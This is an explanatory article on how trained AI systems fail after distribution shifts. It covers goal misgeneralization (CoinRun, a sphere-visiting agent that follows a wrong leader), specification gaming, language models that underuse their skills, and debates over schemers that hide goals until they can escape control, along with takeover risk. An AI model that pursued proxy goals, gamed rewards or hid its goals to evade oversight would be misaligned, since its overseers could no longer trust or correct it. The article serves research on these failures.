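# Breaking down or pursuing the wrong goal: how trained AI systems fail in unfamiliar situations

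## How a learned rule can stop fitting its surroundings

A trained AI system learns its behaviour from examples and feedback, then has to act in situations that differ from its training. Machine-learning researchers have long known that performance often drops in such situations, but the drop can take different forms. The system may lose its competence and get stuck or act more or less at random. It may also stay competent but pursue something its designers never wanted, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists "reliability challenges" and "loss of control" as separate malfunctions of general-purpose AI, and how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations is relevant to both.

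### A coin at the end of the level

Most explanations of goal misgeneralization start from CoinRun, a simple video game in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well game-playing programs handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past stationary and moving obstacles, which kill it on contact, to reach a single coin at the far right. The only reward in the game is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. The game generates each level from a number, so researchers can produce as many different levels as they like.

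The agent is the program that plays the game. At every step it receives the current picture as a grid of coloured pixels and chooses an action, such as running right or jumping. Its policy is the learned rule for choosing an action from what it observes. In CoinRun the policy is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that together turn the pixels into an action.

Reinforcement learning adjusts those numbers by trial and error. The agent plays a level and receives some reward or none, and the learning algorithm shifts the numbers slightly so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Cobbe and colleagues let each of their main agents play for 256 million steps. The agent never receives a description of the task, so the reward, a number, is its only information about what the designers want.

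An agent that practises on only a few levels can do well by memorising them. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on practised ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. An agent needs to practise on widely varied obstacles before it acquires a general skill at running and jumping. Training diversity means how widely the training situations vary, and in which features. Which features vary matters a good deal. CoinRun's levels vary in layout and difficulty, but the coin is always in the same place.

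In the best-known experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on video-game levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Touching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and everything else earned 0. A policy that steers towards the coin wherever it is and a policy that runs as far right as it can, ignoring coins, would both finish every training level in the same spot with the same 10 points. The learning algorithm has only the reward to go on, and the reward doesn't favour either policy. Which one training produces therefore depends on other things, above all on which pattern this kind of network learns more easily.

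Getting the coin is the intended goal, which the designers wanted and rewarded. The right-hand end of the level is a proxy, because reaching it coincided with getting the coin in training but may not elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a proxy goal as one that encourages much the same behaviour as the intended goal in the training environment but not in new ones. A task can have several proxies. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin always lay beside a tall wall, so a policy of heading for the wall would also have earned full reward.

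Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to a random reachable spot in the test levels. With no further training, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. A change like this between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards is called a distribution shift. The term comes from statistics and means here that the training and test levels are drawn from different distributions. It doesn't cover a new arrangement of obstacles from the same level generator, however strange that looks, but it does cover moving the coin, even though a human player would probably not think of the result as a different game.

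### Rules that use few cues

Running right is a good rule until the coin moves. The rule earns as much reward as looking for the coin and needs less information. Psychologists call such a rule a heuristic, meaning a simple rule that uses few cues and works because it fits its surroundings.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made the best-known case that such rules, which he calls fast and frugal, can be excellent. He judges a heuristic by how likely it is to achieve a given goal in a given environment, and doesn't consider it rational or irrational in itself. *Embodied Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 2021) borrows Herbert Simon's comparison of mind and environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, since nobody can explain how scissors cut by looking at only one blade.

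Gigerenzer's main example is catching a ball. A baseball fielder who sees a ball high in the air could, in principle, calculate where it will land from its initial speed and angle, its mass and the friction of the air, though this would still leave out wind and spin. Gigerenzer argues that the arithmetic is easy compared with estimating all those inputs by eye, because every estimate introduces an error. Experienced fielders use a much simpler method, which he calls the gaze heuristic. They fix their eyes on the ball, start running, and adjust their speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. If the ball is not yet high in the air, they run so that its image rises at a constant rate.

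The fielder watches a single cue and never needs to know where the ball will land. Experiments support this description over the idea that fielders unconsciously calculate the landing point. Fielders tend to catch the ball on the run instead of getting there early and waiting, and even good ones are poor at judging where a ball will land.

One cue is enough because of the geometry of the ball's flight, which McLeod and Dienes (1996) credit Seville Chapman with working out in 1968. Suppose the ball flies straight towards the fielder at horizontal speed v, with gravity g as the only force, and lands after T seconds. At time t its height is ½·g·t·(T − t), and it has a distance of v·(T − t) left to cover along the ground. For a fielder at the landing point, the tangent of the gaze angle is the height divided by that distance. The factor (T − t) cancels and leaves g·t/(2v), which grows at a steady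 rate. The growth slows down if the fielder stands too far back and speeds up if the fielder stands too far forward. A fielder who runs so as to keep it steady therefore reaches the landing point when the ball does.

The factor cancels because the path is a parabola, and the rule depends on this feature of its surroundings. Air resistance makes the path of an ordinary fly ball depart somewhat from a parabola, but a fielder who follows the rule still reaches the ball smoothly. McBeath, Nathan and colleagues (2008), in *Paradoxical pop-ups*, describe a class of balls for which the departure is too large.

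A pop-up is a ball that the batter hits steeply upwards with heavy backspin. Air pushes on a spinning ball at right angles to its motion. On a normal fly ball, the horizontal part of that push is weaker than air resistance, so the ball keeps losing forward speed. On a steep, fast-spinning pop-up, it is much stronger than air resistance. It reduces the ball's forward speed on the way up and increases it on the way down, so the path can come to a sharp point at the top or even make a loop. Children learn to catch with low pop-ups. Few of these climb above fifty feet, and nearly all fly close to a parabola. Professionals have to catch pop-ups more than twice as high.

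McBeath and colleagues simulated such flights and computed where a fielder who kept to the rule would run. In one case the fielder runs in too far and has to lurch backwards in the final second. In another he goes back, then forward, then back again. Every change of direction follows from the same rule that serves him well on ordinary balls, though spectators would put it down to clumsiness. The evidence is limited because the running paths come from a model, not from tracking real players. The researchers did compare the paths with what infielders commonly do in games, and former major-league infielders told them that the model matched their experience.

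In *No free lunch in ball catching* (2018), Höfer, Raisch and colleagues gave a simulated catcher a camera image only 18 pixels wide. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to search for a policy that turned the pixels into acceleration. The most accurate policies closely resembled a hand-written version of the rule that Chapman described. This does not show that trained systems tend to learn heuristics, because the researchers had restricted the search to simple policies that could not have predicted a landing point.

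In training, the ball always came from the same side. The pixels on the other side never registered a ball, so the policies' settings for them had no effect on success, and training did not tune them. When the ball came from that side, the learned policies failed. Höfer and colleagues saw no obstacle in principle to fixing this with more varied training. The CoinRun agent's training had a similar gap, because the coin's position never varied.

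Compared with controllers that predict the ball's path, the gaze rule held up better against air resistance that the predictors had left out of their model, but worse against rapid random noise. How well a learned rule works therefore depends on the conditions in which it is used.

### Three outcomes when the surroundings change

After a distribution shift, a policy may still do what its designers intended, it may break down, or it may competently pursue a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) illustrates all three with a single agent from DeepMind. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world full of obstacles and must visit a set of coloured spheres in the right order. The order changes each round, and the agent does not know it in advance. The agent earns a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it could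 copy an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly, and it learned to follow the bot closely.

The researchers first turned the agent's view of the map upside down. The agent got stuck near the top and did nothing coherent from then on. This is a capability failure, in which a system no longer acts competently after the change.

In another test they left the picture unchanged and replaced the expert with a bot that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed the bot, getting past the obstacles as skilfully as before but collecting penalty after penalty. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent after the shift but pursues something other than the intended goal, even though the training reward was correct. "Pursues" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply a wish or inner aim. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation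 in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use the term in the same way for agents in mazes, which chose between unfamiliar objects fairly consistently.

The agent could observe its own penalties. Shah and colleagues hoped it would follow the wrong bot for a sphere or two, notice the penalty, and then explore to find the right order, but this did not happen.

The same trained agent broke down under one shift and followed the wrong leader under another. The outcome depends on both the policy and the shift, so it makes little sense to sort policies into those that break and those that misgeneralize. The same is true in CoinRun. In their conference talk slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure by changing the contrast of the agent's input image, whereas moving the coin leaves the agent's running and jumping intact.

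Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with what Shah and colleagues call specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly written reward. If CoinRun's designers had mistakenly given the 10 points for reaching the right-hand wall, an agent that ran past the coin would have received the full reward, and the mistake would have been the designers'. In the actual experiment the reward was correct. Only the coin gave points, so an agent that ran past it to the end of the level got nothing. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by whether the model still scores well on the reward it was trained on. A model that exploits a faulty reward does, but one that has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly on that reward in the new situation.

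Researchers disagree about how trained systems are likely to fail and how much to worry. Some think learned policies consist largely of heuristics fitted to the training situations, so systems lose their competence in other situations and the result is mostly harmless confusion. Others, including Langosco, Shah and their colleagues, think a system can keep its skills in an unfamiliar situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal, and that a capable agent with the wrong goal can do far more damage than one that has stopped working.

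## How to tell breakdown from pursuit of the wrong goal

Some failures are easy to classify. For example, DeepMind's sphere-visiting agent plainly broke down when its view was upside down. An agent that runs past the coin is harder to classify, because it may be heading for the end of the level or may only have learned to press "right" while nothing is in the way. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. have each published a definition for such cases, but the two definitions sometimes lead to different classifications.

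### Agent or device

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a system's behaviour, using an idea that Laurent Orseau, one of the team, had published earlier with others. The system is either an agent, which has a goal and tends to act in ways that bring the goal closer, or a device, a fixed table that assigns an action to each observation and that nobody has optimised for anything. The researcher records the system's path and calculates how probable it would be under each explanation.

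Nobody knows in advance which goal the agent would have, or which table the device would use. The calculation therefore averages over all the candidates, with a weight for how plausible each one was beforehand:

P(path | agent) = sum over all goals R of P(path | R) × weight of R

P(path | device) = sum over all devices d of P(path | d) × weight of d

These sums are the agent mixture and the device mixture. The weights penalize vague explanations. If 400 goals are equally plausible, each has a weight of 1/400, and a path must fit one of them very well to make up for the low weight.

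Under their formal definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and the agent mixture gives the paths it takes there a higher probability, on average, than the device mixture does. Both conditions are necessary because a system that has broken down also earns low reward, and a successful one also looks like an agent. The same calculation can suggest which wrong goal the system is pursuing, because the probability of a goal R, given the path, is proportional to P(path | R) times the weight of R in the agent mixture.

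To check the definition, the team generated four kinds of path on a 20-by-20 grid, each starting at a random square. In the familiar case, the goal is in its usual place and the path takes the shortest route to it. In the wrong-goal case, the goal has moved, but the path still takes the shortest route to its old place. The broken case imitates a policy that has memorised a single route. The path moves at random for 50 steps, but if it crosses the memorised route, it follows that route to the end. In the robust case, the path leads straight to the goal wherever it is.

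The candidate goals were all the accessible squares plus the intended goal. A device's only input was the type of cell ahead of it (empty, wall, start or goal), which it used to look up one of four moves. Both explanations allowed for occasional random moves. Any single path is very improbable, so the results are negative logarithms, where a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Kind of path | Agent mixture (−log) | Device mixture (−log) | Published probability of "agent" |
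|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Broken | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If agent and device were equally likely beforehand, the probability of "agent" is the agent mixture divided by the sum of both mixtures. For the wrong-goal paths this is e^−14.1 / (e^−14.1 + e^−30), or 1 / (1 + e^−15.9), which is about one ten-millionth less than 1. For the broken paths it is 1 / (1 + e^3), or about 0.05. The published figure is 0.067, which corresponds to a gap of 2.6 between the logarithms instead of 3. Rounding in the table can account for the difference.

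The two figures for the broken paths are also close to what chance would give. Fifty random choices among four moves have a probability of (1/4)^50, and the negative natural logarithm of that is 69.3. So the low probability of "agent" doesn't mean that the device mixture found a hidden table behind the wandering, because neither explanation did noticeably better than calling the moves random.

This is a modest check because the paths came from hand-written rules, not trained networks, and every candidate goal was a square to reach. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful weights are hard to choose for real goals, that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in large environments, and that the method doesn't suit systems of several agents well. For CoinRun, they counted outcomes instead. They classed an agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure, and one that missed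 the coin but reached the end of the level as goal misgeneralization.

The answer also depends on which devices one allows. Suppose a path on the grid runs straight to the right until it meets the edge. Any table with the entry "if the cell ahead is empty, move right" explains the whole path, and a quarter of all possible tables have that entry. Under the agent explanation, the goal must be one particular square out of as many as 400. The device mixture would therefore score higher, even though most observers would say that the path heads for the right-hand side. CoinRun is less simple, because an agent there has to time its jumps, and a table covering every possible screen would be enormous. But someone who accepts enormous tables as devices can describe any policy as a device, however capable the policy is.

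### Capable of the intended goal

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that also covers systems trained without rewards, such as language models. They first define a system as capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a system from scratch. For a language model, tuning may mean rewording the prompt or doing a little extra training on a small set of examples. They call this definition provisional.

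A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view the system as performing the task set by that goal well, without any tuning. The same behaviour is usually consistent with several goals. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

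One simple example involves no neural network. A program books flights for Alice. It scores each flight by its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, each multiplied by a weight, and it searches for weights that reproduce Alice's past choices. Alice's true weights are −1 for price, −5 for stops and −3 for night. She once chose a non-stop night flight at price 7 over a one-stop night flight at price 4 and a one-stop day flight at price 8. Her weights give these flights −10, −12 and −13. The weights 1, −5 and 2 give them 9, 1 and 3, which favours the same flight, but they describe somebody who likes expensive night flights. These weights also reproduce the other past choice in the example, so if the program settles on them, its mistake shows only when it gets a new list of flights and books the one Alice would like least.

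Changing three numbers would make this program choose the flight that Alice wants, so it is capable of that choice, and its failure counts as goal misgeneralization. No setting of the weights would make it choose the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for daytime flights, so it lacks that capability.

### An agent that never learned to see coins

An agent may run past the coin because its training levels never required it to recognise coins, so it never learned to. Langosco and colleagues describe this possibility when they introduce goal misgeneralization: an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere" and competently go to the wrong place. Their definition covers this case because the agent gets a low reward but its path looks purposeful. Shah and colleagues, however, require that the system could have achieved the intended goal. If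 the agent can't quickly learn to find coins, they would call the case a capability failure, even if the agent jumps well.

It's hard to say which description fits the real CoinRun agent. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and also tested the agent on levels with an invisible coin. It earned nearly the same reward as with visible coins, which suggests that it had only ever collected moved coins by bumping into them. An agent that can't see coins would behave this way, but so would one that sees them and passes by. Brief extra training on levels with moved coins might separate the two, since an agent that already recognises coins should need less of it. However, the definition doesn't say how much tuning still counts as quick, so researchers could disagree about the same result.

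The broader definition seems more useful to me for judging harm, because a bystander cares little why a competent machine went to the wrong place.

The narrower definition is more useful for repairing the system, because an agent that can already recognise the coin only has to learn to go to it, while one that can't must first learn to recognise it.

Image classifiers are borderline for a similar reason. Shah and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to label pictures containing a ruler malignant, and a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because every wolf picture in its training set had snow. They think these systems can be interpreted as pursuing the goals of detecting rulers and detecting snow. Langosco and colleagues consider skill and goal hard to separate in such systems. A game-playing agent needs to know how its world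 works and, separately, what to aim for, but a classifier only assigns labels, so "detects snow well" and "detects wolves badly" may describe the same fact.

It can be unclear what a language model's training rewarded. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet the model gave detailed advice to a user who asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suspected goal misgeneralization, because if the training contained few harmful questions, the goal "give an informative answer" would have fitted it as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. In that case the reward was at fault, and this is specification gaming. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the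 case open. Settling it would require knowing how the raters would have scored a polite refusal.

### Whether the goal is only in the description

Both definitions infer a goal from behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that such a measurement instead shows how well a formal model fits a system.

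Their main argument is about how finely to describe a goal. When a mouse runs through a maze to a piece of cheese, its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food, and it could be to eat the cheese now or to claim it for later. All these descriptions fit, and it's easy to add more. The CoinRun agent raises the same problem because it could be pursuing any of several proxies.

Rajcic and Søgaard don't expect looking inside a system to help much, because very different internal arrangements can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence, because researchers who look for goals inside networks usually study activations (the numbers a network computes while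 processing an input) rather than weights.

The usual reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. On his account, a goal can be a description, and some descriptions are still better than others. "It heads for the end of the level" correctly predicts what the CoinRun agent generally does in levels that nobody has generated yet, while "it collects coins" does not. Such a description can also predict the behaviour of Brown and Young's maze agents, which chose fairly consistently between unfamiliar objects. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the measures aren't misguided, and mainly want researchers to state their modelling assumptions and keep to settings where these hold. The objection still applies in that several goals may predict behaviour equally well until someone finds a situation where their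 predictions differ.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. For a candidate goal, the method predicts how a system with that goal would act at each level of competence, assuming as little else as possible. The score is how much better the best of these predictions fits the system's actual behaviour than a guess that every action is equally likely.

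In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal chance, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal "get the cheese" is that the mouse goes towards it with probability 0.8. The average log probability this prediction gives to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin-flip guess gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its moves just as well.

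The measure partly answers the objection about fineness. In another experiment, the team widened the target area on a small grid from one square to four and computed the best policy for each size. The policy's score for the official goal fell, because more policies could now succeed by accident. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest target squares and a narrower goal predicted that better. So among goals that fit, the measure gives a higher score to the one that rules out more alternative behaviour.

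MacDermott and colleagues note that the score holds only for the situations in which it is measured. They suggest that a true goal might be one that still predicts behaviour after a distribution shift, and a spurious goal one that predicted it only before the shift, but they leave this to future work. By that standard, collecting coins was the CoinRun agent's spurious goal. The score can also be misleadingly low if the researcher doesn't think to measure what the system is pursuing, and it may be impractical to compute for large systems.

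### When a system does less than it could

A low score on the intended goal may mean that the system can't reach it or that it doesn't use the skills it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

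A value of 1 means the system does as well as its skills allow, even if it does badly. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure blocks as often as it likes, with a random error of about 10 per cent each time. The researchers gave the model the measuring task alone and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers a builder with those errors would choose and compared them with the towers the model built.

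The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most scored below 1, which represents full use of a model's skills, on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. All of these models are now old, so the method matters more than the scores. Testing the component skills one by one is a practical alternative to quick tuning, and it shows that a system can underperform without breaking down or taking up another goal.

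Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's activations as well as its moves. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, walk across a grid to a target square, with the whole map given as text. They also trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct from the model's activations where the target, the walls and the model were. The reconstructed map was often wrong. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were correct on the reconstructed one. Someone who saw only the moves could have concluded that the model wasn't heading for the target, when it may have been heading there using a faulty map.

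That figure probably overstates the effect. There are only four moves, and on an open grid two of them often shorten the route, so some mistakes would match a wrong map by luck. Overall, the model's moves agreed with the real map somewhat better than with the reconstructed one. Editing the activations changed the model's choices only when the researchers edited every layer at once, so they haven't shown that the decoded map guides its moves.

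Arghal and colleagues also placed a useless key on some grids. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key, yet it still reached the target in 98.9 per cent of runs. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This isn't goal misgeneralization by either published definition, because the model nearly always did what it was supposed to do. But it suggests that a proxy can influence a system's behaviour without replacing the intended goal.

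### A procedure for a new case

1. Work out how the training reward, or the people who rated the system's answers, would have scored the new behaviour. If it would have scored well, the fault lies in the reward, and the case is specification gaming.
2. Name a specific task that the system still does well in the new situation, and check that it does this task much better than a random policy would. If there is no such task, the case is a capability failure. Repeated attempts help, but consistency alone proves little: a system that gets stuck in the same corner every time has low error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from inconsistency between attempts, and is still broken.
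3. Write down the intended goal, the suspected wrong goal and the simplest fixed rule that would explain the behaviour. Then create new situations in which the three lead to different actions, and see which one predicts best. If the fixed rule does as well as the suspected goal, there is no reason yet to speak of a goal.
4. Find out whether the system could have achieved the intended goal. Hide the intended target and see whether the behaviour changes, test the necessary skills one at a time, or tune the system briefly. If it couldn't have, Langosco's definition still makes the case goal misgeneralization and Shah's makes it a capability failure, so say which definition you are using.

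## The case that brittle rules break down harmlessly

Predicting how a future system will fail depends on understanding how its competence works. On one view, competence consists of rules fitted to the training situations, so outside those situations a system loses its skills as well as its intended goal. It might cause accidents, but it wouldn't work steadily towards something its designers never wanted.

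This case combines arguments from several authors, none of whom makes all of it. They were mostly responding to a different worry, that a very intelligent AI system with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it relentlessly and disempower humanity in the process.

### Hot messes and reflexes

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) comes closest to the conclusion that brittle rules break down harmlessly. He writes that an AI system can be misaligned because it narrowly pursues the wrong goal or because it pursues no consistent goal at all. He thinks the second is more likely in practice and compares its risks to those of industrial accidents and misinformation.

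People who fear an AI takeover usually assume that a highly intelligent system would also be highly coherent, meaning that one fixed goal would explain nearly everything it does. Sohl-Dickstein doubts this because humans, who seem to be the most intelligent animals on Earth, constantly undermine their own plans. He also notes that when the language models of early 2023 misbehaved, they were almost never pursuing a definite goal, and small changes in a prompt's wording or in the random seed could change the result.

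He tested the idea with a small survey of acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Some of them listed 60 animals and other organisms, well-known people, organisations and machine-learning models. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence and six others by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

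The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so it's unclear what the coherence ranking measured. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests it could mislead because people may understand fewer of a crow's actions than of a sea anemone's, and mistake their own ignorance for the crow's incoherence.

He also concedes that a less coherent system may still be more effective. Its effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If the total grows tenfold while the fraction falls from a half to a fifth, effective capability still quadruples. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* raises the related objection that asking how much a system influences its environment is more useful than asking how coherent it is. So the theory is reassuring only if coherence falls fast enough to outweigh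 the growth in capability, and rankings can't show how fast either changes.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a mechanism for such failures. It lists gaps in the usual argument for AI catastrophe, but doesn't claim that they can't be filled. One gap concerns what it means for a system to have a goal. A utility maximiser always takes the action that best serves a fixed measure of outcomes, so it has a reason to seize any resource that might help. Many systems could make an outcome more likely without behaving like this, and Grace calls these systems weak pseudo-agents.

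Her example is a machine built from a huge number of reflexes of the form "if X, then Y", such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough of them, it could tidy a house reliably. But nothing in the machine works out how to make a house tidy, so she wouldn't expect it to find new ways of tidying or to stay reliable in unfamiliar situations.

Grace sees commercial pressure in both directions. Customers want a system that can work out the strategy for itself, but they don't want the side effects of one that maximises a goal they stated slightly wrongly. She guesses that the training methods of 2022 produced something closer to the reflex machine than to a maximiser, but says that "present systems aren't the concern."

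### When skills and target fail together

The only reason to say that Grace's machine has the goal of tidying is the reflexes that move it around the house. If they misfire, it has no separate goal for its other skills to serve. Belrose and Pope (2024) take a similar view of trained networks in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They think an AI system learns "a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics", and that people may or may not choose to describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal.

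Step by step, the shared-failure argument is this:

1. A system's skills are rules that fit its training situations.
2. Its choice of target comes from rules of the same kind.
3. A shift that makes the target rules misfire takes the system outside the situations that its rules fit.
4. The skills therefore misfire too, and the system can't competently pursue a wrong target.

Belrose and Pope don't go this far. They argue against the claim that training will probably produce schemers, meaning systems that hide their own goals and behave well until they can escape control. They put the chance of schemers arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Belrose has since described the essay's section on goals as "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who reject the main argument. They also leave open which learned patterns become more influential in unfamiliar situations.

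One thought experiment illustrates how a fitted rule might fail without becoming dangerously clever. A hospital's planning system asks a language model for many plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. One might fear that, given enough plans, the system would find ruthless ways to avoid lawsuits, such as blackmailing the administrator into cancelling all surgery.

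Belrose and Pope expect nonsense instead, such as an instruction to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, which would still leave the patient without the operation. The classifier learned from past plans, in which talk of cleaning and checking went with safety, so a plan full of such talk would score better than a cunning one.

The third step of the shared-failure argument depends on the unstated premise that a shift which breaks one set of rules also breaks the others. That would follow if all the rules used the same cues, but they don't have to. In CoinRun, the rules for getting past an obstacle depend on how obstacles look and how the character moves. Moving the coin breaks only the connection between the coin and the end of the level, which no jumping rule relied on. By contrast, when DeepMind's researchers turned the picture upside down for their sphere-visiting agent,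 they disturbed nearly every visual cue, and the agent lost its skills and its target together.

The premise is therefore true of some shifts and false of others. *Will capabilities generalise more*, a list of arguments on both sides from the discussion forum LessWrong, includes a general reason to expect it to hold, which is that optimal planning takes too much computation, so the abilities systems can acquire may not divide clearly into goals and skills. *A central AI alignment problem* instead predicts that when skills carry over to domains far from training, good behaviour will not.

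### Fifty steps in a row

A system that keeps most of its skills may still be too unreliable to do serious damage, if that takes a long series of correct actions. If a plan has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability p^n. A 50-step plan therefore succeeds about 60 per cent of the time when each step has a 99 per cent chance of success, but about 0.5 per cent of the time when each step has a 90 per cent chance.

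On this calculation, a shift that lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99 to 90 per cent would hardly show in any single action, but it would ruin almost every long plan, including plans for reaching a wrong goal.

The weak point is independence. A system that notices a failed step and tries again can recover, so one mistake no longer decides the outcome. Let d be the probability that the system notices a failure and can redo the step. The probability q that a step ends well is then

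q = p + (1 − p)·d·q, which gives q = p / (1 − (1 − p)·d)

With p and d both at 0.9, q is 0.9/0.91, or about 0.989. This raises the chance of completing all 50 steps from about 0.5 per cent to about 58 per cent, and requires about five extra attempts on average.

| Success per attempt | Failures noticed and redone | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | 60.5% |
| 90% | none | 0.5% |
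| 90% | 50% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 58% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |

Some simple rules include this kind of repair. A fielder who uses the gaze heuristic doesn't need every stride to be accurate, because they correct the last error the next time they look at the ball.

Errors can also cluster. Suppose a system is so confused in one run out of ten that it fails every step, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. It succeeds at 90 per cent of steps on average and completes 90 per cent of its plans. Repeated attempts also make success more likely. If a plan succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time, 200 independent attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success, provided that the failures don't alert anybody.

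Repair has limits, however. Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, argue in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) that random variation in a system's behaviour usually accumulates over a long task unless something actively corrects it. Averaging several attempts at a question reduces the variation in proportion to their number, but an agent usually can't reset its surroundings and start again. If 10 of the 50 steps allow no second try, and p and d are both 0.9, the chance of completing the plan drops from 58 to about 22 per cent.

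Noticing errors is also a learned skill, and a shift could weaken it along with the rest. In the table, a system that catches only half its failures completes the plan about 7 per cent of the time. Whether the chain-of-steps argument is reassuring therefore depends mostly on how well error-correction survives a shift, and can't be judged from the per-step success rate alone.

### Why steady pursuit takes training

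Hägele and colleagues also give a more general reason to expect failures that serve no goal. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, which has a state and a rule for how the state changes. As the model writes or acts, its state traces a path through a space with a huge number of dimensions. An optimiser is a much narrower kind of dynamical system, whose changes all serve to lower one fixed score, called a loss.

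The team writes that the optimisers of a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. Loosely, a system picked at random would never be one, just as a random point in a square never falls exactly on a given line. The claim is clearest for exact optimisers. A system that only makes steady progress towards a goal is less unusual, because small changes to its rule usually don't stop the progress.

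In a summary on a blog run by the AI company Anthropic, Hägele and colleagues extend the argument to steady progress, writing that the number of constraints it requires often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. As a rough illustration, if each dimension of the state is divided in two, ten dimensions give 2^10, or 1,024, regions, and each further dimension doubles that number. The system's rule must push towards the goal in every region. If each push is in a random direction, it has an even chance of being towards the goal, and the chance that all 1,024 are is 1 in 2^1,024.

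Critics of the paper objected that every useful property is rare in this sense. Hardly any dynamical systems produce grammatical English or do arithmetic, but language models do both, because training doesn't pick systems at random.

Belrose and Pope give an example of the same point, though they were criticising a different argument. Networks trained on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers learned to add pairs they hadn't seen, even though nearly all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers on most other pairs. So the rarity of a property is a poor guide to how likely training is to produce it.

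In reply, Hägele and colleagues accepted that nearly every interesting property is rare, and said this was their point, because designers almost always have to work hard to get such properties. Designers have to train a model both to act as an optimiser and to follow human intentions, and Hägele and colleagues say it isn't clear which will prove more robust. They expect capable models to become better at reaching the outcomes they were trained for, and they want to know what the remaining errors will look like. In their own measurements, models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer.

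The reply saves the argument but leaves it much weaker. It gives a reason to think that models won't learn to pursue goals consistently unless developers work at it, but AI companies are doing that work because they want models that can finish long and difficult tasks. Training may also fix inconsistency without fixing a wrong goal, because a model that drifts off course fails its training tasks, while a model that pursues a proxy can pass all of them, as the CoinRun agent did.

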